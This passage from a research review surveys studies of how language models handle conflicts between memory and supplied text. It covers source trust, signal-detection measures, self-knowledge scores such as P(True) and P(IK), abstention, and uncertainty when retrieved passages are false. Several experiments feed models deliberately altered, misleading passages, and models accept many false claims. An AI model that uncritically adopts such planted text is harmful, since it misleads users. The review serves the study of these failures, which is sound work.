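Wallat and colleagues then gave the models a short passage with each question and told them to evaluate it critically and decide whether to answer from the passage or from memory. The six models that write out their reasoning before answering adopted false answers about stable facts in 58% to 94% of cases. When a passage gave the true new answer about a changed fact, they answered correctly in 52% to 83% of cases. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, adopted 57.8% of the false answers and answered correctly in 63.7% of the cases with true updates, so it accepted false birthplaces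 and similar errors almost as readily as real changes. Because the models were told to evaluate the passage, a simple habit of answering from the text is a less convincing explanation here than in experiments without that instruction.

Wallat and colleagues also found that models accepted the passage about as often whether or not they could answer the original question correctly without it. This clearly departs from the formulas, in which b should matter a great deal. Part of the explanation may be that some correct answers were lucky guesses.

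The models' written reasoning suggests where the process failed. A second language model read 1,000 samples of it for each condition. When gpt-oss-120b was given a false passage about a stable fact, it recognized whether the fact could change in 79.0% of the samples, but used this to resolve the conflict in only 3.5%. With true passages about changed facts, the figures were 90.9% and 62.9%. It therefore often used the possibility of change as a reason to accept a text, but hardly ever used its absence to reject one. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, usually didn't notice the conflict. This evidence is weaker than the answers themselves, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

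### Whether language models weigh sources correctly

Early research on knowledge conflicts studied models that relied too much on memory. According to Wallat and colleagues, a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues found that models tended to repeat memorized names even when the prompt contradicted them. Later models were more likely to follow the text. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), Jian Xie and colleagues found that models readily accepted a coherent text that contradicted their memory, but favoured their memory when the prompt contained evidence for both sides.

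*ClashEval* (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, varied how far a retrieved answer was from the truth. Models adopted the retrieved answer less often when it was less plausible, and when they had been more confident in their own answer. Both effects match the direction the formulas require, but they concern only b and don't show how a model responds to information about the source.

Several newer experiments vary the source of a claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept the claim the same and changed only a sentence stating what percentage of the time its source had been correct. Models followed the claim more often when the stated percentage was higher. They were also particularly likely to follow a claim presented as the official output of a lookup tool.

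To find out whether they use it to the right degree, an experimenter needs an exact benchmark. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) provides one for multiple-choice questions with four options. If a source has accuracy s, it names the right option with probability s and each wrong one with probability (1 − s)/3. Its hint should therefore change the log-odds of the option it names, meaning the logarithm of the odds, by:

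log(3s / (1 − s))

A source that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its hint should have no effect. A source that is right 95% of the time should raise the log-odds of the hinted option by 4.0, and one that is right only 5% of the time should lower them by 1.8, because its hint is evidence against that option. The experiment tested a Qwen and a Gemma model with nine stated accuracies from 0% to 100%. Both models moved toward the hinted option even when the stated accuracy was at or below chance.

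Outside experiments, readers are rarely told how accurate a source is, so they have to know how reliable a website is from its name. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested models in this situation with 132 news sites and questions that have numerical answers, such as the percentage of Americans who viewed God as a judge in 1973. They first asked a model for its own estimate. They then told it that one of the sites had given a figure, and asked for a new estimate. The figure was either the true value or a third, half, twice or three times that value.

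A model should change its estimate more when the new figure comes from a more reliable site (source discernment) and when that figure is closer to the truth than its own estimate was (truth discernment). The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in nearly 670,000 trials, and both kinds of discernment were close to chance. A site's popularity influenced the models about twice as much as its reliability did, although neither had much influence. Larger and newer models did better on truth discernment but not on source discernment.

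Weak truth discernment may just reflect ignorance, since a model that doesn't know what Americans thought in 1973 can't tell whether a new figure is closer to the truth. This fits another of the study's findings, that models used outside information best on the sets of questions where their own estimates were already most accurate. Weak source discernment is harder to excuse, because a reader who doesn't know the answer has more reason to consider where the figure came from. Still, the ratings describe the sites as news sources, and it isn't clear how much they should matter for a statistic from an old survey. Experiments with invented entities, which a model can't know anything about, test the use of source cues more directly.

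Ashkinaze and colleagues also hold that a model whose first estimate was correct should never change it in response to a false claim. Respondents in a survey of 299 American users endorsed this standard, but it is stricter than the formulas. Under the formulas, a reader who guessed correctly without being sure should defer to a source that is usually right, even when the source is wrong.

There is some evidence that larger models revise their beliefs more sensibly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared the belief changes that models from five families made in response to evidence with those that Bayes' rule requires. The correlation was higher for larger and more capable models. But a correlation stays high even if every change is too large by the same amount, so a model could do well on this measure and still place too much trust in sources that are no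 better than chance.

### Telling texts apart and distrusting all of them

If a model accepts fewer false texts after an intervention, it may have become better at recognizing them, or it may have become more likely to reject any text, true or false. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, separates these two changes.

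The theory assumes that each text gives the reader an impression of how believable it is. The impressions from true texts and from false texts form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, and the reader accepts everything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

d′ = z(share of true texts accepted) − z(share of false texts accepted)

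The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. If the reader merely raises its threshold, it accepts fewer texts of both kinds and d′ stays the same. Three imaginary readers show the difference:

| Reader | True texts accepted | False texts accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Suspicious | 60% | 43% | 0.43 |
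| Selective | 90% | 43% | 1.46 |

A test that used only false texts would show the same improvement, from 80% to 43%, for the suspicious reader as for the third reader, which distrusts selectively. The suspicious reader's blanket distrust makes it reject 40% of the true texts, and it is no better than the trusting reader at telling true from false.

If both kinds of error count equally, blanket distrust leads to fewer mistakes than trust only when more than about 45% of the texts are false. When 10% are false, the trusting reader handles 83% of the texts correctly and the suspicious reader 60%.

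An instruction to be more sceptical of everything lowers r in the earlier formulas by the same amount for every source. This makes the reader less likely to believe each report but doesn't help it tell true reports from false ones. It can do that only if r or b differs between true and false reports.

Pradhan and Goley tested whether instructions could make models distrust sources selectively. They showed six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated a figure such as a company's customer retention. One source disagreed with the other three and supported its estimate with statistics that were either valid or impossible, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the number of customers surveyed. A score of 0 means the model's own estimate followed the other three sources, and 1 means it followed the dissenter.

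Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically made almost no difference. When Pradhan and Goley gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical checks to perform, Opus 4.5's scores fell to 0.50 for valid statistics and 0.28 for impossible ones. They call this blanket scepticism, because models whose scores fell for impossible statistics also scored lower for valid ones.

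Their own figures support a more favourable reading. The gap between the weight given to valid and to impossible statistics widened in all six models. It grew from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. The checklist seems to have helped the models tell the two kinds apart while also changing their general level of trust, which fell in some models and rose in others. Qwen 32B, for example, gave more weight to both kinds. But Pradhan and Goley wrote the checklist with the planted errors in mind, and a developer would seldom know in advance which flaw to look for.

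## What it means for a model to know that it does not know

A model that weighs its own answer against a text needs an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Researchers get this estimate in four main ways: from the probability of the answer's tokens, from the agreement between repeated answers, and from two measures called P(True) and P(IK). These four methods estimate different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

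### Four measures of self-knowledge

Token probability takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes it anyway. But it measures how likely the model was to write those exact words. A model might put all its probability on answers that name Tami Lynn as the singer, but divide it between "Tami Lynn", "It was Tami Lynn" and "The singer was Tami Lynn". Each wording then has a lower probability than the answer they share.

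Semantic entropy corrects for this by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simpler version of the measure, p(c) is the share of the answers that fall in group c, and:

semantic entropy = − Σ p(c) ln p(c)

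If all ten answers name Lynn, the entropy is 0, however they phrase it. If five name Lynn and five name the same other singer, it is 0.69, and if they name ten different singers, it is 2.30. A high value is a sign of what Farquhar and colleagues call a confabulation, a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling.

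Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 in tests on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that answered without any supplied text. An entropy that ignores meaning scored 0.691, and P(True) scored 0.698. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as a misconception from its training data or the 41 repeated wrong answers in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*. It can also miss an error when a false passage in the prompt leads every sample to the same wrong name.

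P(True) and P(IK) come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, who studied models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. To get P(True), they had the model propose an answer to a question. They then showed it the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it would answer correctly.

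| Measure | What it estimates | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The chance of writing these exact words | Many correct wordings make it too low |
| Semantic entropy | How much the answer's meaning varies between samples | A wrong answer that never varies looks certain |
| P(True) | Whether a particular answer is correct | Models tend to find their own answers plausible |
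| P(IK) | Whether the model would answer this question correctly | It may only reflect how hard the question looks |

P(True) is closer to judging a text than its usual description as self-evaluation suggests. Kadavath and colleagues call it a question about the world, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who proposed it. They also note that a language model typically has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text someone else wrote. Estimating P(True) for "Anne Archer" is therefore much the same task whether the model generated the name or read it in a passage. P(IK) is about the model itself, because two models can differ in which questions they answer correctly.

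### Predicting success before answering

Without examples in the prompt, the models' P(True) scores were poorly calibrated and usually stayed close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially on questions with short answers. For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

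When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the models' accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A general bias against such options may partly explain why the models in *MisleadQA* seldom chose "Insufficient information" after reading a false text.

Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to produce P(IK). For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and calculated the share that were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

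P(IK) transferred unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, it reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on a story-completion task. Adding arithmetic, coding and story completion to the training raised the AUROC for word problems to 0.752. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor even where the AUROC was good, so a developer couldn't assume that a P(IK) of 70% on a new kind of question meant a 70% chance of a correct answer.

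These scores don't prove that P(IK) measures self-knowledge. Obscure questions are hard for every model, so a classifier that recognized obscurity would also do well. To separate the two explanations, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training data and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions that only it got right and 40.8% on those that only model B got right. Model B's averages were 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on model A's. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the gap is only about six points, so general difficulty could still explain much of the score.

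A high P(IK) doesn't always mean that the model has learned a fact. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

### When "I know" rises because of a text

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question, using questions without any accompanying text. They then tested the models on questions with text added. One question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The largest model's P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across trivia questions, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them.

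This is sensible behaviour, since the article does make a correct answer more likely. But with the article included, P(IK) estimates whether the model can answer using everything in the prompt, rather than from parametric knowledge alone. The model can answer "Idaho" without having known anything about rodeo.

The rise also doesn't show that the model judged whether the article was reliable. Suppose someone changed "Idaho" to "Utah" throughout. The altered article would still be sufficient, but the model's real chance of answering correctly would fall to almost zero. If P(IK) rose to 78% again, it would be measuring sufficiency. Only a lower score for the altered article than for the original would indicate that the model had judged reliability, and Kadavath and colleagues didn't make this comparison. The training also gave the model no opportunity to learn to judge reliability, because none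 of the training questions came with a false article.

Their experiment with hints comes closer. They added three kinds of hint to math word problems. Good hints gave the steps of a correct solution. Wrong hints were the 52-billion-parameter model's own solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Irrelevant hints were for other problems.

P(IK) generally rose as the model saw more of a good hint, and fell when the hint was irrelevant. Wrong hints produced lower scores than good ones, although Kadavath and colleagues describe the models as "partially fooled" by them. The lower scores are some evidence that the model was sensitive to the quality of a text. However, a reader can check a mathematical hint by redoing the calculation, since the problem supplies all the numbers, but can't check a factual claim this way, such as whether the hall of fame is in Idaho or Utah.

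### What models encode about familiar names

Some researchers look for self-knowledge inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into a few components from a large set. Many of these components, called features, correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a tone.

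"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. In the middle layers, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The first responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the second to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Llama-3.1-8B had similar features.

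Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the chat versions of the models were answering. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they stopped the model from using this feature, it declined far fewer questions about unknown names. Turning up the known-name feature had a smaller average effect, but in one case the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to describe. These effects were all weaker in the two larger models.

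The models were worse at reporting this information than at encoding it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether the model was sure it knew a name, it favored "yes" even for unknown names.

Experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest a related mechanism, in which the model declines to answer by default. Features that promote replies such as "I can't answer" are active from the start of a conversation, and features for known names suppress them. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because it doesn't recognize his name, but it answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan.

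This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them made the model decline to answer. The researchers needed unusually strong interventions to produce such effects, which suggests these features are only part of the mechanism.

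Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined familiar names more systematically, using LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They distinguish two ways of getting a birthplace wrong. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model may also follow a real but misleading association, and say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu because his name often appears near Chicago in its training text.

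To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed more than they did on average for correct answers, the error counted as associated with the name. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 without a strong association. The next table shows how well two measures told each kind of error apart from correct answers:

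| Measure (LLaMA-3-8B) | Errors without a strong association | Errors from an association |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, so token probability was no better than guessing for errors like Obama's birthplace. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something and indicate little about whether the recollection is true. Their sorting method explains part of the contrast, because it selects errors that resemble correct answers on one internal measure. But the resemblance also appeared in parts of the model they hadn't used for sorting.

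Training the model to decline had the same limitation. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse when its answer had no strong association, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions where an association had misled it, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. Even when trained directly on errors caused by associations, the model refused only 33% of new ones.

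These errors are also more common for famous subjects, making up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. If a model recalls that Obama was born in Chicago and then reads a text that says he was born in Honolulu, it has to choose between the two, and it may have little internal indication that its own answer is wrong.

### Questions that have no answer

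The experiments so far concern questions that have an answer, whether or not the model knows it, but some questions have no answer. Researchers often use both kinds to test whether a model "knows what it doesn't know", which makes the results hard to interpret.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) separated answerable questions that a model gets wrong from unanswerable ones. He used SelfAware, a collection of answerable questions and questions without a determinate answer, many of them philosophical. He gave up to 300 of these questions to each of five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5). For each model, he then sorted the questions into ones it answered correctly, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

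For each model, Wagner trained simple classifiers on two sources of information. One was output confidence, which combined the average token probability with the model's uncertainty about its first token. The other was the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. The AUROCs across the five models were:

| Source of information | Correct or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
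|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Output confidence was a fair guide to whether an answer was correct but nearly useless for telling whether the question had an answer. The models were about as confident on unanswerable questions as on answerable questions they got wrong. A system that abstains whenever confidence is low will therefore treat both alike, even though searching for more information could help only with the answerable ones.

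The figures of 0.97 to 0.99 measure a property of the question, not the model's self-knowledge. The answerability classifier gave nearly the same scores to questions the model got wrong as to those it got right, even when Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of the training data. A question about an obscure singer would count as answerable whether or not the model had ever encountered her name.

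Wagner also shows that much of the success on SelfAware may not depend on the language model. A classifier given only the words in each question, without their order, reached an AUROC of 0.87. The unanswerable questions come from different sources than the answerable ones and use different vocabulary, so a probe can do well by recognizing the kind of question.

To reduce this problem, Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B the same factual questions about real countries and invented ones. The probe from SelfAware, which was not trained on such questions, scored 0.76. Output confidence scored higher, at 0.90, because the model was less confident when it didn't recognize a country. Output confidence seems to fail mainly on questions that the model answers fluently even though they have no valid answer.

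Asking the models directly gave mixed results. Wagner used a simple form of P(IK), asking each model whether it could answer the question correctly. On SelfAware, this method scored 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the Qwen models.

Using both answerability and confidence scores can help a system decide when to answer. Wagner capped the share of unanswerable questions a system could answer at 15% and the share of wrong answers it could give at 50%. With a threshold for each score, Llama-3.1-8B kept 12 of its 16 correct answers in the final test, compared with 5 when it used a confidence threshold alone. A formula that merged the two scores kept 13, so the advantage comes from using both scores and doesn't depend on separate thresholds. These figures could easily change in a larger test because they are based on only 16 correct answers.

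Some questions are impossible because they break a formal rule. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, give the example of cot(−540°), which is undefined, though a model may answer 0. They tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on matched pairs of possible and impossible problems in mathematics and coding. A single direction in the activations, read before the model began to answer, separated possible from impossible problems with an average AUROC of 0.939. This is stronger evidence than the SelfAware result because the problems in a matched pair can differ only in the feature that makes one of them impossible.

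The models often answered the impossible problems anyway. To test whether the internal signal could affect their answers, Du and Hu strengthened it. On solvable coding problems, Mistral-7B switched to treating the problem as invalid in 2.1% of replies at the lowest strength and 35.4% at the highest. Random directions had almost no effect. The signal was nearly unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, which may explain why a model that readily refuses dangerous questions still tries to answer impossible ones.

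Wagner does not claim that his findings hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more, and larger models may well assess themselves better. Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with size, and Farquhar and colleagues saw signs of the same trend for P(True).

### False claims inside the question

The question "In what year did Anne Archer record 'I'm Gonna Run Away from You'?" has no correct answer, because the singer was Tami Lynn. Researchers call the assumption that Archer recorded the song a false presupposition. The question itself is misleading text, and a good reply has to reject that assumption.

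Such questions involve both judgements. A model might decline to answer because it can't recall a year, which requires only self-knowledge. That reply would be honest, but the user would still believe that Archer sang the song. To correct the user, the model must judge a claim that the user takes for granted. This is probably harder than judging a claim in a supplied passage, because the user is asking about the year, not the singer.

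Wagner tested the same five models on CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE contain a false presupposition. He used 500 of these and 500 sound questions. Since both kinds come from the same forum, their vocabulary differs much less than in SelfAware, and the classifier that sees only words reached an AUROC of just 0.59. The ranges for the five models were:

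| Method of detecting a false presupposition | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| P(True) for the model's own answer | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| P(IK), asked in the prompt | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Asking whether the question's assumptions are sound | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.69 to 0.73 |

The models were about as confident answering questions with false presuppositions as answering sound ones. Asking them to check the assumptions helped a little, except with Qwen2.5-3B, which approved nearly every question. The hidden states contained more information, but far less than the results on SelfAware suggested. A simpler method that compares average hidden states did somewhat better, scoring 0.74 to 0.78.

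Wagner also tested whether an instruction could make the models correct false presuppositions in their answers. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions with false presuppositions and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, it never explicitly challenged a false presupposition. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false presuppositions but also 57% of the sound questions, so the instruction mostly made it distrust questions in general. In one mistaken challenge, it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

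He then used the probe on hidden states to decide which questions should get the instruction. The probe selected the 35% that looked most suspicious, and the model answered the rest with the ordinary prompt. Wagner repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. The last column of the table uses his figures to calculate d′, the measure of how well a reader separates true from false:

| Model | Who gets the instruction | False presuppositions challenged | Sound questions challenged | d′ |
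|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All questions | 74% | 57% | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions the probe selects | 42% | 14% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All questions | 76% | 78% | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Questions the probe selects | 41% | 16% | 0.77 |

The probe made both models more selective. When Wagner instead gave the instruction with a random 35% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 26% of the false presuppositions and 20% of the sound questions, so the improvement didn't come just from giving the instruction less often. But the probe also made both models miss more than half of the false presuppositions.

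Wagner says that the probe roughly tripled the precision of the challenges, but his figures imply a smaller gain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of challenges that concerned a false presupposition rose from 56% to 75%. These percentages also depend on half of the test questions having a false presupposition. If only a quarter did, as in CREPE as a whole, the share would rise from about 30% to 50%.

A model can correctly challenge a false presupposition and still give a wrong correction. Wagner used an automatic check to compare the models' challenges with CREPE's reference corrections. When every question came with the instruction, the check found valid corrections for 47% of the false presuppositions with Llama-3.1-8B and 61% with Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the corrections it rejected were valid but worded differently from the reference, while others contained new errors. For example, a model might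 correctly deny that Anne Archer sang the song but then name another wrong singer.

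## Confidence and abstention when evidence is missing or misleading

A model can be good at judging whether it knows the answer to a closed-book question, but lose that ability when a text is added to the prompt. To test for this, an experimenter has to ask the same questions with different texts and record the model's confidence each time.

### Uncertainty before and after a false text

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two passages, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Fanar1-9b and Gemma3-12B, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the misleading texts. A question counted as mostly right if at least 10 of a model's 15 answers were correct, and as mostly wrong if at most 5 were.

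When given true texts, the models mostly gave correct answers to many questions they had mostly got wrong before, and their uncertainty fell, as it should. With misleading texts, the share of correct answers clustered near zero. On questions the models had mostly got right before but now mostly got wrong, their uncertainty stayed low or fell, most clearly in Gemma3-12B.

Zhou and colleagues computed two kinds of uncertainty from the logits of each token. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) comes from ambiguity in the material, such as a question with several acceptable answers. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) comes from a lack of evidence, so more information could reduce it. The method takes the K highest logits, a₁ to a_K, and treats each as an amount of evidence for its token. If a₀ is their sum:

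AU = − Σ (aₖ / a₀) × (ψ(aₖ + 1) − ψ(a₀ + 1))

EU = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

The digamma function, ψ, is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so AU is high when the logits are similar in size. EU is low when the logits are large overall.

The next table applies this to the question about the president of the United States. The last two columns are calculations from the five logits that Zhou and colleagues list for each case:

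| Text before the question | Top first token | Its logit | EU | Its probability among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Joe" | 30.62 | 0.045 | 98% |
| A claim that Oliver Trump won the 2024 election | "Ol" | 45.28 | 0.033 | above 99.9% |
| A request to think about who won | "I", as in "I don't know" | 23.25 | 0.051 | 87% |

Here both measures agree. Qwen2.5-7B was surer of the invented president than it had been of Joe Biden.

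### What the measure can and cannot show

The two measures don't always agree. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. If two tokens have logits of 20 and 10, the model gives the first a probability of 99.995%. If both logits rise by 10, to 30 and 20, the probability stays the same, but EU falls from 2/32 (0.0625) to 2/52 (about 0.038).

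AU has a similar problem. In this example it rises from 0.62 to 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two tokens. Such a high value implies that the two tokens are almost equally likely, although the model would pick the first one practically every time.

A text that raised all the logits would lower EU without making the model's choice any more certain. This could explain some of the fall in EU that Zhou and colleagues observed. Ruling it out would require repeating the comparison with probabilities or with the agreement among the 15 answers.

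A longer answer could also lower the score, which averages the ten tokens with the lowest EU. With no text, Qwen2.5-7B answered only "Joe Biden", so the average had to include the name. When given the false text, it answered "Oliver Trump is the president of the United States", where most of the words after the name are easy to predict. If answers based on a text were generally longer, they would score lower even if the models were no surer of the name.

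The analysis also leaves out the questions where uncertainty was most likely to have risen. If a misleading text left a model undecided, with 8 right answers out of 15, the question counted as neither mostly right nor mostly wrong and was excluded.

The main finding probably holds despite these doubts, because the models gave wrong answers so consistently after misleading texts. But the fall in EU doesn't measure how much surer they became. In an additional test on Natural Questions, the uncertainty of gpt-oss-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, stayed fairly stable. Zhou and colleagues consider this a sign of better calibration, though a well-calibrated model would have become less sure.

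The title of the study's workshop version, *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*, overstates what the experiment tested. Zhou and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty about the answer but never asked them whether a text was reliable. A model can be certain which answer a text supports even when it has reason to doubt the text.

### How much a probe adds

The most successful type of probe in Zhou and colleagues' study averaged the hidden states of several tokens, chosen by their uncertainty or position. Each cell in this table gives the AUROC for token probability, followed by the AUROC for that probe:

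| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b | 0.597, 0.734 | 0.774, 0.765 | 0.757, 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.591, 0.761 | 0.774, 0.786 | 0.635, 0.699 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.545, 0.733 | 0.806, 0.818 | 0.683, 0.786 |

On TriviaQA, which asks ordinary trivia questions, the probe added almost nothing. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it added 0.14 to 0.19. This roughly fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that token probability misses errors that come from a strong but false association. The figures may slightly overstate the probe's benefit, because Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the tokens and reported the best.

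Zhou and colleagues report conflicting results for a score that multiplies AU and EU, tested with Gemma3-12B on TruthfulQA. In the version published at the AAAI conference, they give it an AUROC of 0.790, which is better than any of their probes. In the longer version from March 2026, they give 0.489, which is slightly worse than guessing.

All these tests used questions without supplied text, so they don't show whether a probe would flag the Oliver Trump answer. A model that copies a name from a text may be in a different internal state from one that recalls a misconception. To test this directly, researchers could train and evaluate the probe on answers that models gave after reading true and false texts.

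### Why ordinary uncertainty measures fail with retrieved text

A text that contains an answer makes that answer easy to produce, whether or not it is true. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, worked out how a good measure of uncertainty should respond to a text. They proposed five rules, which they call axioms, comparing a model's answer with and without the text:

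| The model's answer | The text | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports it | Fall |
| Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise |
| Changes | Supports the new answer and contradicts the old one | Fall |
| Changes | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new one | Rise |
| Stays the same | Is unrelated | Stay about the same |

They tested several existing measures, including semantic entropy, with a search step that returned irrelevant documents, one that always ranked the right document first, and several ordinary ones. The measures satisfied only two of the axioms and violated the other three in most cases. Adjusting the scores to better fit the axioms improved their AUROC.

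The axioms assume that the text is true and doesn't contradict itself, and they can give the wrong result when this assumption fails. Suppose a model answers "Tami Lynn" with no text and "Anne Archer" after reading the altered passage. The passage supports the new answer and contradicts the old one, so a measure that satisfies the third axiom would show lower uncertainty for the new answer, even though that answer is wrong.

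Soudani and colleagues also have a version of the axioms that uses an answer key. In that version, changing the answer from Lynn to Archer counts as going from right to wrong, so uncertainty should rise. But a system in use has no answer key, so it can only check whether the answer agrees with the text.

A newer confidence score makes the same assumption in a different way. Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, sample answers to a question with and without the text and compute:

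entropy reduction = semantic entropy without the text − semantic entropy with the text

A large reduction means the text narrowed down the answers, which the method treats as a reason for confidence. A small neural network combines the reduction with the agreement among all answers from both conditions.

If a model doesn't know who sang the song, its ten answers without a passage might name ten different singers, giving an entropy of 2.30. With the original passage, all ten answers name Lynn, and with the altered one, all ten name Archer. Both passages reduce the entropy by 2.30, and the agreement among all twenty answers is about the same in each case, so the score can't be used to distinguish the passages. It could be more useful if the model already knew the singer, because ten answers naming Lynn and ten naming Archer would agree less than twenty naming Lynn.

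The score reached AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.96 on five question sets with Llama-3-8B and Qwen-14B. Yuan and colleagues kept only questions that the text could answer, so a wrong answer usually meant that the model had misread or ignored the text. These results don't measure how well the score works when the text is false.

### Missing and altered passages compared

Setiawan built GRAB-RAG, the test with the Anne Archer passage, to measure abstention on the same questions as the evidence gets worse. Each question comes with five passages in one of four conditions:

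- Supportive: every passage contains the evidence for the answer. Natural Questions has only one such passage per question in this test, so it appears five times.
- Degraded: three of the passages contain the evidence, and two are related passages without the answer.
- Missing: all five are related passages without the answer.
- Misleading: one passage has a false answer in place of the true one, and the other four are related passages without the answer.

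A program makes the false passages by replacing every mention of the answer. It may swap in a name of the same type, shift a year by 10 to 30 years, or change a number. In one passage, the baseball broadcaster Jaime Jarrín took office as president of India. The program produced suitable replacements for 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions and 330 of 500 from HotpotQA. Setiawan checked 200 by hand and judged 13% to be broken, including one where the Dutch Empire became Samuel Adams Brewery. Leaving these out hardly changed the results.

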